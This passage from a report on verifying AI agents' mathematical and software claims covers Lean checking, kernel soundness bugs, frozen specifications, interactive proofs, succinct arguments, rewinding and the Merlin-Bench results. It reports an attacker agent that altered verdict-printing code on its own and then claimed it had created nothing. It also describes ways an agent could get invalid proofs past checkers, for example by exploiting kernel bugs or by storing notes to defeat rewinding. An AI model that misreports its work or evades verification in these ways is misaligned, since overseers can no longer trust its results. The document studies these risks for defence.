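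### Who can afford to run it

Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem, to look at the proof. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard recounts that he put the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete all his files, and quickly ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. It compiled once Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. A clean build on a machine that size takes 5 hours and 52 minutes.

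The overseer had to use the prover's computing power to run the check. That was reasonable here because other people could repeat the check elsewhere, but an overseer who distrusts the prover shouldn't rely on the prover's computer.

Much of the work of compiling a Lean proof is running tactics to build the proof terms. Lean can export the finished terms to a file, which a checker can read without running any tactics. This made a large difference for the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge released the proof, found with Claude, on 20 November 2026, and it has 17 million lines in 175,187 files. According to *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), an independently written checker called nanoda checked the full export in under 28 minutes.

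Many people also had enough computing power for the full build. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens had compiled the library and obtained the same export file by the next day. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a separate check on University of Waterloo servers, in which nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions, theorems and other declarations that the results depend on.

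An agent can also make a proof faster to check by asking the overseer to trust more software. Lean's kernel is slow at large calculations, so Lean has a command, `native_decide`, that runs a calculation as ordinary compiled code and adds the answer to the proof as an axiom. The proof in *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) depends on 1,215 of these axioms. Anyone who accepts it has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that bugs in the compiled code have led to proofs of `False`, a statement that should have no proof.

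Rechecking a proof later can also require new work. Moving the Fermat proof from Lean 4.30 to Lean 4.33 changed 7,620 of its 29,511 proof files, and 5,672 needed individual repair. An overseer who wants to compile an old proof with a newer, safer version of Lean may therefore need the agent's help again.

### Bugs in the checker

A single bug in the kernel can be enough to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. This is a good reason to keep the kernel small, and for years doing so seemed to work. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the kernel throughout the release history of Lean 3, the previous version.

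On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that Lean 4 accepted. Under the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number, halve it when it is even, triple it and add one when it is odd, and keep going, you always reach 1. The disproof had no gaps or extra axioms, and the checker nanoda also accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced it to a bug in Lean's kernel and reduced it to a short proof of `False`. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after the report. According to their postmortem, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kumar produced the file with AI assistance.

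According to the release notes for version 4.32.2 (Lean, 2026), the same file exploited a different bug in each of the two checkers. The nanoda checker never had the kernel's bug, but it had an unrelated one, which its developers had only just fixed.

A second checker adds limited protection against an agent that searches for a way to get its proof accepted, even if the two checkers have no flaw in common. The agent can find one bug in each and exploit both in the same file. Each additional checker makes the search harder, but the checkers' error rates don't multiply as they would for proofs that go wrong by accident.

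Other bugs fixed in 2026 show that a second checker often helps. The table uses the notes just mentioned and those for versions 4.32.1 (Lean, 2026) and 4.34.0 (Lean, 2026). `comparator`, described below, is a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources.

| Bug in Lean, and date of the fix | Who found it | Effect on other checks |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel accepts bad input from a program in the same process, 22 July | Patrick Hulin with GPT-5.6 Sol | `comparator` is not affected |
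| Collatz bug, 28 July | Ramana Kumar | `comparator` is affected; nanoda failed through a bug of its own |
| Kernel's stored comparisons depend on their order, 14 September | Daniel Selsam with OpenAI's internal models | nanoda catches both known exploits |
| Kernel skips a test on some types, 14 September | Selsam, as above | nanoda also accepted the false proof; Lean4Lean probably would not |
| A memory counter overflows, 14 September | Selsam, as above | Kernels that don't use Lean's runtime are safe |

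All three September bugs require deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician who makes an honest mistake is very unlikely to trigger one. This is less reassuring for an overseer checking an AI agent's work, since training can reward an agent for getting proofs accepted by any means. De Moura's reaction to the Collatz case was "This is going to keep happening" (quoted in Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

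Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead an overseer. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a short, nonsensical "proof" with Lean's blue checkmarks beside it. The cause was an error, since fixed, in how Lean split strings of text.

*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) points out that any proof that a kernel is correct has to be carried out in some further theory, so the overseer then depends on that theory. In practice, people combine partial safeguards. For the Riemann hypothesis, they used Lean's own kernel and several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. An invalid file would pass all of them only if each had a bug.

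### Trusting neither the agents nor the solvers

Philipp, whose two-step refutation appears above, has built a system around the assumption that any agent may be wrong or may try to cheat. AI agents write all its code and proofs. A person decides what to build and reviews each specification, but nobody reviews the rest.

After the review, the specification is frozen. Software blocks the agents working on the task from editing it, so they can't make their job easier by weakening the goal. They can still report, with evidence, that a specification is unworkable.

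The system accepts a solver's answer only with a certificate, and most certificate formats have two checkers. Agents write the first in Isabelle, another proof assistant, along with a proof that whatever it accepts is true. Separate agents write the second, which is faster, in Rust and verify it with a tool called Verus.

Verus also has a weakness, because it turns questions about a program into queries for a solver called z3 and accepts the answers without checking them. Philipp therefore had the agents modify z3 to write certificates, and then certified every answer that Verus had relied on, including those used to verify the checkers. All 3,726 queries passed. Two checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and the other 16 went through a separate chain with only one checker. This took about as long on a laptop as Verus's own verification.

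The perfect score is weak evidence about other software, because the 20 packages were the three checkers and 17 small examples that Philipp already had or that an agent wrote to explore Verus. The defects the project found are more informative. Three existing proof checkers had errors, including drat-trim, a standard checker for DRAT proofs. Four solvers, including z3 and clasp, sometimes report that a problem has no solution when it has one. Another solver wrote valid proofs about a different problem from the one in its input.

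Philipp's agents made serious mistakes that their own tests didn't catch. A program that compares Verus's queries with their intended meaning needed six independent reviews and failed four of them, although it had reported full success each time. In one case, two parts of the system interpreted the same symbol differently, so the system certified a false query.

Philipp then planted defects to see which ones the system would stop. The verified checkers rejected all five false LRAT proofs, but the surrounding tools let through two of three edits to frozen specifications, two of four hidden gaps in proofs, all seven tests that tested nothing, and all three changes to the code that prints the verdict. After repairs, none of these got through, but the repairs targeted exactly these attacks. One agent playing the attacker had changed the verdict-printing code on its own and then reported that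 it had created nothing.

Freezing a specification keeps agents from changing it but doesn't make it correct. Philipp writes that no tool can check whether a specification is correct, and relies on review and testing.

### A proof of the wrong statement

Buzzard gives an example of Fermat's Last Theorem misstated in Lean. In ordinary notation, the misstated version says that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ when all four letters stand for natural numbers and $n$ is at least 3. This is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. But the statement looks right, and Lean compiles the code.

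This mistake would show up eventually, because nobody can prove a false statement if the checker is sound, but it could waste a lot of work first. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes three false statements that survived several rounds of an agent's own review. The agent kept leaving gaps in the proofs and proposing bigger and bigger rewrites until a person found counterexamples. The paper recommends rechecking the statement when an agent gets stuck on the proof.

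A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. Suppose the courier company asks for a proof that every route in a plan is shorter than 200 km. A plan with no routes satisfies this, and the proof takes one line.

Sometimes the formal statement isn't the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. According to Buzzard, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for roughly 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. An overseer told only that a paper comes with a Lean proof could easily assume, wrongly, that the proof covers the main theorem.

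Even a short statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Axiom, an AI company, has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked them all carefully. He considers the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct. This makes sense because a mistake in the definition of one group would probably leave the real group off the list, making the theorem false. The proof gives weaker protection against a definition that is too broad.

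### How much there is to read

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and computer science, all with Lean proofs. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) reports that the proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, so a person has to read less than 0.3% of the material. The statement for one contested result, a counterexample to a conjecture by Alain Connes, is 223 lines long.

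The statement files are harder to read than their length suggests. For 38 theorems, they contain 218 definitions of their own instead of using Mathlib's versions of the main concepts. The file about a problem in computational complexity defines its own Turing machines and its own version of NP. An auditor of the Connes result has to know the relevant branch of algebra, read Lean fluently and be willing to spend days on it. Few people qualify, and OpenAI's records list the files only as "agent-reviewed".

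Kallel and El Louadi use the Connes result to show that a Lean proof may not end an argument. Within a day, a critic claimed that the groups in the proof lack a property the conjecture requires, and people were still arguing about it four weeks later. But Kallel and El Louadi say the Lean statement includes that property and defines it in the standard way. If so, the accepted proof establishes that the groups have it, unless the checker is wrong. Any remaining doubt is about the other definitions.

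Small differences between a formal statement and the intended one are easy to miss, even in careful work. Thomas Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that equal balls can't fill more than $\pi/\sqrt{18}$ of space, about 74%. Kallel and El Louadi cite an observation that the version he proved bounds the density within a radius $r$ by $\pi/\sqrt{18} + c/r$, where the constant $c$ may depend on the arrangement of the balls. The intended statement has one constant for all arrangements. The 74% limit still holds because $c/r$ goes to zero as $r$ grows, but the formal theorem is weaker than the intended one, and a proof kernel would not detect the difference.

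There are good ways to reduce the reading. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts everything needed to understand its main theorems into one file of 170 lines. The tool `comparator` then confirms that the theorem in the full project exactly matches the one in such a file. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a mathematician who worked on the original paper helped check the formal statement and every definition under it. The easiest case is a statement already in Mathlib, as the Riemann hypothesis was, because experts had examined it before anyone had a proof to defend.

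Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can ever take over the task of checking that a formal statement matches an informal question. A mechanical check would need a formal version of the question, and somebody would then have to check that version. They take the argument from the philosopher James Fetzer, who made a similar point in 1988 about programs and physical computers. The argument shows that no *proof* can establish the match, but it leaves open whether a program could judge the match well without proof, as a human expert does. The Claude agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem caught several false statements by reading one another's work, although reviewers also passed some that others later found to be wrong.

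Fetzer's original case still matters for software. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports a proof about xv6, a small operating system, that takes 1.6 million lines to cover 6,657 lines of code. The theorem is about xv6 running on a mathematical model of a processor. While working on the proof, the team found 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the processor model. If they had missed the bug in the model, the proof could have been correct for the model but not for a real processor.

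### When the paper and the Lean proof differ

Many AI results come as a paper for people to read and a Lean proof for computers to check. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows why it can be a mistake to treat the Lean proof as a check of the paper.

A chatbot was asked to turn a short argument into Lean. The argument was that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$, because it equals $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The conclusion is true, but the factorization is wrong. At $x = 0$ the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. The chatbot found the correct factorization, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid Lean proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof might have thought the original argument was correct.

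An agent that revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it can be expected to work around any errors in the paper. The kernel checks whether the code proves the theorem, but it has no access to the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI proved that solutions can blow up under a smooth outside force. At one point, OpenAI's paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean proof needs five. Elsewhere, the Lean proof reaches a different bound by a different method.

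None of this casts doubt on the theorem. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code shows it to be correct, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Their dispute with OpenAI is about whether the Lean code formalizes the paper. How much that matters depends on the goal. An overseer who wants to know whether solutions can blow up has the answer, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative bound in another proof has to check it in the paper, because Lean has verified only the five-derivative bound.

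They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the other worst-case results in this area, this rules out a method that works for every text. It doesn't rule out comparing a particular paper with its Lean proof, which they did for two of the estimates.

### The dispute over machine-checked mathematics

In 1979, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people believe a theorem because mathematicians have read it, doubted it, simplified it and used it, and that long mechanical proofs would never get this treatment. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's 722 papers, which they call industrial pollution. They object that the formal statements may be wrong, that the checkers are themselves unchecked software, and that a proof nobody can read is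 useless even if it is correct.

An accepted proof can still rest on definitions that don't capture what people meant. Euler's formula is a good historical example. It says that a solid with $V$ corners, $E$ edges and $F$ faces satisfies $V - E + F = 2$. The formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame, which gives 0, and for a cube with a hollow inside, which gives 4. Mathematicians needed about a hundred years of counterexamples to work out which solids the formula applied to. A proof assistant would have checked a proof against whatever definition of a solid somebody typed in.

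Their case against the checkers is weaker. They say nanoda failed in the Collatz case because of blind spots it shared with Lean, but Lean's developers found two unrelated bugs. They also treat OpenAI's withdrawal of several papers as evidence that its automated process is unreliable. Buzzard mentions three retractions, all because of a sign error, but none of those papers had Lean code, so if anything they are a point in favour of formal proofs.

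DeMillo and Lipton are right that any check of software eventually relies on something unchecked. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 argument that even code you have inspected can be unsafe, because the compiler may have inserted malicious code into the program. But an overseer can use checkers written in different languages and built with different compilers, so that a single compromised tool is not enough to make all of them accept an invalid proof.

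Hales, who spent years on the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, takes the opposite view. He most values mathematics for its consistency and its reliability in support of science. A formal proof serves that aim because a computer has checked it exhaustively, down to the foundations. He also addresses the worry that Lean's logic might be inconsistent. Lean uses type theory, whereas most mathematicians learn set theory, but a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner showed how to translate each into the other, with some axioms added to set theory. So a contradiction in Lean's logic would be a problem for far more of mathematics than Lean. Errors in the program are much more likely, and people can find and fix them.

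*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) agrees with the 1979 paper that acceptance is a social matter, but holds that that paper was wrong about where the process would lead. When a computer helped prove the four colour theorem in 1976, people asked whether they could trust the program. In 2005, Georges Gonthier answered by having a general-purpose kernel check the proof. Mathematicians now direct some of their scrutiny at kernels, definitions and statements, which they reuse for thousands of proofs.

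The remaining objection, about usefulness, is DeMillo and Lipton's complaint that a machine-verified proof conveys a single bit, "verified" or "not verified". An overseer deciding whether an agent met its goal needs exactly that bit, but it is nearly useless to someone who wants to learn from the proof. Anthropic published the Fermat proof, for example, without comments, and according to Claude's own assessment, roughly two in five of the theorem statements in its files repeat one from another file word for word.

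People are trying to turn such proofs into something readable, but whether they can is still an open question. Within two days of the Riemann hypothesis announcement, Rubinstein had posted a 265-page guide to the proof, written with the help of three AI systems. The guide reduces the result to thirteen statements in ordinary mathematical language, none of which yet has a complete proof outside Lean.

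## Interactive proofs, in which the overseer questions the agent

A certificate or formal proof is a finished document that somebody has to check in full. Some certificates run to many terabytes, and if NP and coNP differ, some true claims have no short certificate in any format. An overseer who can question the agent can avoid both problems, but has to accept a small chance of error.

In an *interactive proof*, the verifier asks the prover questions that depend on random choices, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the idea, according to *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024). A prover that follows the protocol can get true claims accepted. However much computing power a prover has, it has only a small chance of getting a false claim accepted.

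The questions have to be unpredictable. A prover that could predict every question could write down the whole conversation beforehand, and that text would be an ordinary certificate.

### Telling two graphs apart

A *graph* is a set of points with links between some of them. Two graphs are *isomorphic* if renaming the points of one turns it into the other. The renaming is a short certificate that they are isomorphic. If two graphs are not isomorphic, nobody knows of a short certificate that works in every case, and no known algorithm decides whether two graphs are isomorphic in polynomial time. *Deterministic $n^{O(\log n)}$ Graph Isomorphism Algorithm via Inherited Decompositions* (Hajiaghayi and JafariRaviz, 2026) proves a bound of $n^{O(\log n)}$ steps for graphs with $n$ points, so the exponent still grows with the size of the graph.

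Suppose an agent claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. The overseer secretly flips a coin to pick one of them, shuffles the names of its points, sends the agent the result, and asks which graph it came from.

If the claim is true, the shuffled copy matches only one of the two graphs, so an agent with enough computing power can always answer correctly. For example, one graph might be a hexagon and the other two separate triangles. Both have six points, each with two links, but the agent can tell which graph was copied by checking whether the copy is in one piece.

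If the claim is false, a shuffled copy of the first graph looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the second. The copy contains no information about the coin flip, so the agent is right half the time whatever it does. With a new coin flip and a new shuffle each round, a cheating agent has a $2^{-23}$ chance, about one in 8.4 million, of answering correctly in all 23 rounds. The overseer can also send all 23 copies at once, because the coin flips are independent.

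The overseer only has to shuffle names and compare answers, not solve the problem. But while anyone can check a certificate, the conversation convinces only the overseer, who flipped the coins. Someone who reads the record later can't rule out that the overseer told the agent the answers.

### The sum-check protocol

The graph protocol works for one problem. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a far more general protocol, the *sum-check protocol*, which lets an agent prove the value of a sum with too many terms for the overseer to add up.

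An agent claims that the values of the polynomial $g(x,y) = 2x + xy$ add up to 5 when $x$ and $y$ each range over 0 and 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which keeps only the remainder after division by 101. The four values are 0, 0, 2 and 3, so the claim is true. An overseer could easily add these four numbers, but with 300 variables it would have to add $2^{300}$.

1. The prover adds up over $y$ and leaves $x$ open. It sends the result, $g(X,0) + g(X,1) = 5X$. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total: $0 + 5 = 5$.
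2. The verifier picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7, and computes $5 \times 7 = 35$. The prover now has to show that $g(7,0) + g(7,1) = 35$.
3. The prover sends $g(7,Y) = 14 + 7Y$. The verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 35: $14 + 21 = 35$.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say 4, and gets $14 + 28 = 42$. It then works out $g(7,4)$ from the original formula, gets 42 as well, and accepts.

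Now suppose the agent claims that the sum is 6. It can't send $5X$, because $0 + 5$ isn't 6, so it sends a false polynomial, such as $6X$. The verifier picks 7 and gets 42, when the true value is 35. In the next round the agent has to defend the false claim that $g(7,0) + g(7,1) = 42$. The correct polynomial adds up to 35, so the agent sends $14 + 14Y$, which adds up to $14 + 28 = 42$. The verifier picks 4 and gets 70, but $g(7,4)$ is 42, so the verifier rejects the claim.

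The agent's false claim goes undetected only if the verifier happens to pick a number at which the false polynomial agrees with the correct one. $6X$ and $5X$ agree only at 0, so if the verifier had picked 0, the agent could have answered honestly from then on.

Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points when the modulus is prime. With $m$ variables, degree at most $d$ in each, and modulus $p$, a false claim therefore survives with probability at most

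$$\frac{dm}{p}.$$

In the example this is 2/101, or about 2%. A larger prime makes it negligible. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Merlin-Bench, a benchmark that uses $p = 2^{61} - 1$ for sums with up to 400 variables and degree at most 5, so the error is below $2^{-50}$. These sums have at least $2^{288}$ terms, but the verifier only checks one short polynomial per variable and evaluates the original formula once.

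### From sums to PSPACE

Sum-check can also prove that a problem has no solution. The first step is to turn logic into arithmetic. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, "not $x$" becomes $1 - x$, "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $1 - (1-x)(1-y)$. The four clauses in Philipp's small example of an unsolvable formula turn into

$$\bigl(1-(1-x)(1-y)\bigr)\bigl(1-(1-x)y\bigr)\bigl(1-x(1-y)\bigr)\bigl(1-xy\bigr).$$

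For each of the four combinations of 0 and 1, one of the factors is 0, so the sum is 0. In general, the sum is the number of solutions, so proving that it equals 0 proves that no solution exists. For $n$ variables, the modulus has to be larger than $2^n$, because otherwise a formula with solutions could give a remainder of 0.

So an overseer can check a coNP claim, such as "no route of 186 km or shorter exists", in one round per variable, even if every written proof of it is enormous.

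In 1992, Adi Shamir extended the method to claims such as the courier's "on time whatever the traffic does", where "there is a move" alternates with "for every delay". The prover expresses "for every $y$" by multiplying the values at $y = 0$ and $y = 1$, and "there is a $y$" by combining them with the rule for "or". Each of these steps can double the polynomial's degree, so after 50 of them the polynomial could be too long to send. One solution is for the prover to replace every higher power of $x$ with $x$ itself, which works because only the values at 0 and 1 matter and $x^2 = x$ at both. The verifier checks each replacement with another random question.

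Interactive proofs also can't handle problems outside PSPACE, because a program with polynomial memory can go through every possible conversation, one at a time, and work out how often the best possible prover would succeed. The class of problems with interactive proofs, *IP*, is therefore exactly PSPACE. The courier company can check a claim about $7 \times 10^{23}$ sequences of delays without seeing the agent's strategy. This result doesn't depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproven assumption, but it does assume that the computation is fully written out. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) note in *How to Avoid Debate* that the result doesn't carry over to computations that query people or databases.

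### What the honest prover has to compute

In Shamir's theorem, the prover has unlimited computing power. A real agent might know that a claim is true and still be unable to answer the overseer's questions. For example, a SAT solver might refute a formula with 1,000 variables in a few minutes. To prove the same result by sum-check, the agent would have to add up the formula's values at points such as 7 and 4, where the formula has no logical meaning. The solver's shortcuts generally don't help compute these sums, and the obvious method takes about $2^{1000}$ steps.

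Designing the solver around the proof can help. *iSMC* (2026) describes a model checker (a program that tests whether a system can reach a forbidden state) that certifies its results by interactive proof. It uses binary decision diagrams, which represent Boolean functions in a compressed form that makes many sums of this kind quick to compute.

In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum took a different approach and asked for proofs that are cheap on both sides. In a *doubly-efficient* interactive proof, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier needs far less time than the computation itself. Their protocol treats the computation as a circuit, with layers of gates that add or multiply the values of two gates in the layer below. Let $V_i(z)$ be the value of gate $z$ in layer $i$, with the output in layer 0. Then

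$$V_i(z) = \sum_{a,b} \Bigl[\mathrm{add}_i(z,a,b)\bigl(V_{i+1}(a) + V_{i+1}(b)\bigr) + \mathrm{mul}_i(z,a,b)\,V_{i+1}(a)\,V_{i+1}(b)\Bigr],$$

where $\mathrm{add}_i(z,a,b)$ is 1 if gate $z$ adds gates $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise, and $\mathrm{mul}_i$ does the same for multiplication. This is a sum over 0/1 variables, namely the binary digits of the gate numbers, so sum-check can turn a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below. After the last layer, the claim is about the input, which the verifier has. A layer of a million gates takes about 40 rounds, because each of the two gate numbers has 20 binary digits.

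The number of rounds grows with the number of layers, so the method suits computations with few layers. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues describe the original result as covering polynomial-size circuits with very few layers, and mention a later protocol for any polynomial-time computation that uses little memory. According to *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014), the honest prover may need only a constant or logarithmic factor more time than the computation itself.

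These protocols prove that a particular program gives a particular output on a particular input. If a route planner wrongly reports that 187 km is the shortest possible route, the agent can still prove that the planner gave that output. Gurobi's nine false reports of optimality would have passed such a check. It makes more sense for the agent to run a certificate checker and prove that the checker accepted the certificate. But the certificate is then part of the input, which the overseer still has to read once, so this doesn't help if the certificate is 174 terabytes long.

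### Proofs that hold only against bounded provers

An overseer can avoid reading a long certificate by accepting a weaker kind of soundness. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (2026) distinguishes *statistical soundness*, which holds even against provers with unlimited computing power, from *computational soundness*, which holds only against provers that run in polynomial time. Theorists call a protocol with only computational soundness an *argument*. A *succinct* argument is much shorter and quicker to check than the certificate it replaces.

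Joe Kilian's 1992 construction works for any claim in NP. The prover rewrites the certificate in a code that spreads any error across a large part of the text. It then computes a short fingerprint of the coded text with a hash function and sends the fingerprint to the verifier. The verifier picks a few random positions, and the prover reveals what is there, with evidence that it matches the fingerprint. A cheating prover would have to find two texts with the same fingerprint to change its text after seeing the positions. Such pairs exist because fingerprints are shorter than texts, but nobody knows a practical way to find one for a good hash function.

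Silvio Micali then removed the need for a conversation. The prover computes each "random" question itself by hashing everything it has sent so far, which is called the *Fiat–Shamir transformation*. The result is a single file that anyone can check, and blockchains use such proofs widely. The method works for sum-check because the random numbers can be public, but not for the graph protocol, where the verifier has to keep its coin flips secret.

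In a live conversation, the overseer sees every failed attempt to cheat. Fiat–Shamir removes the live verifier, so the agent can try millions of variations privately and publish only the one that passes. An error of $2^{-23}$ is therefore much too large. The security proof also treats the hash function as perfectly random, which no real hash function is. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* notes that the proof doesn't carry over to real hash functions in full generality, although many consider it strong evidence of security.

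Relying on assumptions about what is hard to compute may be unwise when the prover is a very capable AI system. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) warn in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that AI is bringing such assumptions under increasing scrutiny. They cite the AI results against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and a subexponential algorithm for the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem that works only if those results are correct. Many digital signatures rely on that problem being hard. A theoretically faster algorithm needn't break any key in use, and some arguments depend only on hash functions. Still, an overseer who relies on computational soundness assumes that the agent can't find an attack that people have missed.

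Guan and colleagues propose avoiding cryptography by using the overseer's control of the agent's computer. The overseer saves a snapshot of the agent just after it has computed its long message, asks one question, restores the snapshot, and asks the next. The agent can't adjust its second answer to fit the first question, because it has no memory of that question. This rewinding replaces the fingerprint and works against provers with unlimited computing power. In a test based on an existing succinct argument about a hash function, the prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster with rewinding than with cryptography. The method fails if the agent can store notes somewhere the overseer doesn't rewind, and an overseer who reaches the agent only through another company's service can't use it.

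Sum-check arguments can also verify a language model's own computation. *Sable* (2026) describes one that proves a model's output matches, bit for bit, what its weights produce. An overseer can use this to confirm which model produced an answer, but not whether the answer is right. About 19,000 of these proofs reveal enough to reconstruct all the weights, so the system as built is suitable only for models whose weights are already public.

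### Models that prove their own answers

A model that scores 99% on a test can still be wrong about the question an overseer has just asked. Amit and colleagues therefore train *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verification program. The program's soundness holds for every question and every possible prover, so it hardly ever accepts a wrong answer. The model's *verifiability*, the share of questions on which it gets its answer accepted, is only an average over some distribution of questions, and a model may often fail to prove a right answer.

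They tested this with greatest common divisors. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6, and the proof is a pair of integers, here −1 and 3, because $-1 \times 84 + 3 \times 30 = 6$. The program checks this equation and checks that 6 divides both inputs. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides the left side of the equation, so it divides 6 and cannot be larger than 6. The same reasoning applies to other inputs, so the program never accepts a wrong answer.

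The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, and its inputs were numbers up to 10,000. The last column gives the false rejection rate for an overseer who accepts only proved answers.

| Training | Right answers | Proved answers | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – | – |
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% | 39% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% | 21% |
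| Examples that include intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% | 3% |

The first self-proving model gave the right answer almost every time but could prove only three answers in five. Training it on intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, which computes the proof, closed most of that gap with almost no loss of accuracy. The models also proved more answers than they could have if limited to the number of steps shown in training.

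This experiment is less general than the theory. The model sends only one message and the verifier asks nothing, so the proof is a certificate. Each skill also needs its own trained model and its own verification program. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) contrasts these hand-written verifiers with its own approach, which trains the verifier too. A trained verifier could cover goals for which nobody can write a verification program, but the guarantee would no longer hold for every question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, so the guarantee is also lost if the verifier is a person.

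### Merlin-Bench

Interactive proofs traditionally have a wizard, Merlin, as the prover and King Arthur as the verifier. Merlin-Bench puts AI agents in Merlin's role. It has 100 cases from 15 families of problems, in three tiers:

- 36 cases ask for a certificate in a single message, such as a maximum flow through a network with a matching bound.
- 40 cases need a conversation. They include graph non-isomorphism, sum-check, the layered circuit protocol and Shamir's protocol.
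- 24 cases use existing tools: Lean, the programming language Dafny, and DRAT.

An agent has ten minutes and one attempt per case. A false claim would pass a conversation with probability below $2^{-23}$. In five of the six interactive families, a prover that follows the protocol always succeeds, so unlucky questions can't explain an agent's failure in those families.

Many of the cases are easy for an agent that spots the hidden structure. In one case, both graphs have at least 1,400 points with three links each, but only one of the graphs can be coloured with two colours so that linked points always differ. An agent that notices this can quickly answer all 24 of the verifier's questions.

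Shu and colleagues tested ten models in agent programs such as Codex and Claude Code. The table shows six of them. The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra are averages over three runs.

| Model | Single certificate (36) | Conversation (40) | Lean, Dafny, DRAT (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25.0 | 21.0 | 16.0 | 62.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
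| GPT-5.6 Terra | 19.7 | 9.3 | 12.3 | 41.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Knowing an answer and proving it under a protocol are separate abilities. Every claim in Merlin-Bench is true, so an agent asked to show that two graphs differ already knows, in effect, that they do. Even so, the best model completed only about half of the conversations. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 found the same number of certificates, but DeepSeek completed four times as many conversations. The agent program may explain part of that difference, since Kimi ran in Codex, where DeepSeek completed 7 conversations instead of 12.

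Shu and colleagues also looked at why Sol and Terra failed in one run of the 40 conversations. Sol had found a suitable method in 8 of its 16 failures and Terra in 7 of its 31, so Terra more often failed without finding one. Practical errors, such as sending a badly formatted message or losing track of the conversation, occurred in 17.5% of Sol's runs and 45% of Terra's. Sol's failed runs lasted 532 seconds on average, close to the limit of 600, so it would probably have done better with more time.

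Hints had very different effects on Terra, which completed 9 of the 40 conversations without any:

- Practical advice, such as to record the verifier's messages and leave time for the final submission, raised this to 14.
- A general description of how to approach the type of problem left it at 9. Terra found a suitable method more often but then failed to carry it out.
- An expert's explanation of how the particular case was built, with a strategy for solving it, raised it to 22.

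Removing the agents' tools had the largest effect. On 18 of the certificate cases, Terra fell from 10 successes to 2 and Sol from 12 to 2. Almost all the successes depended on writing and running code, so these scores measure the whole agent, not just its language model.

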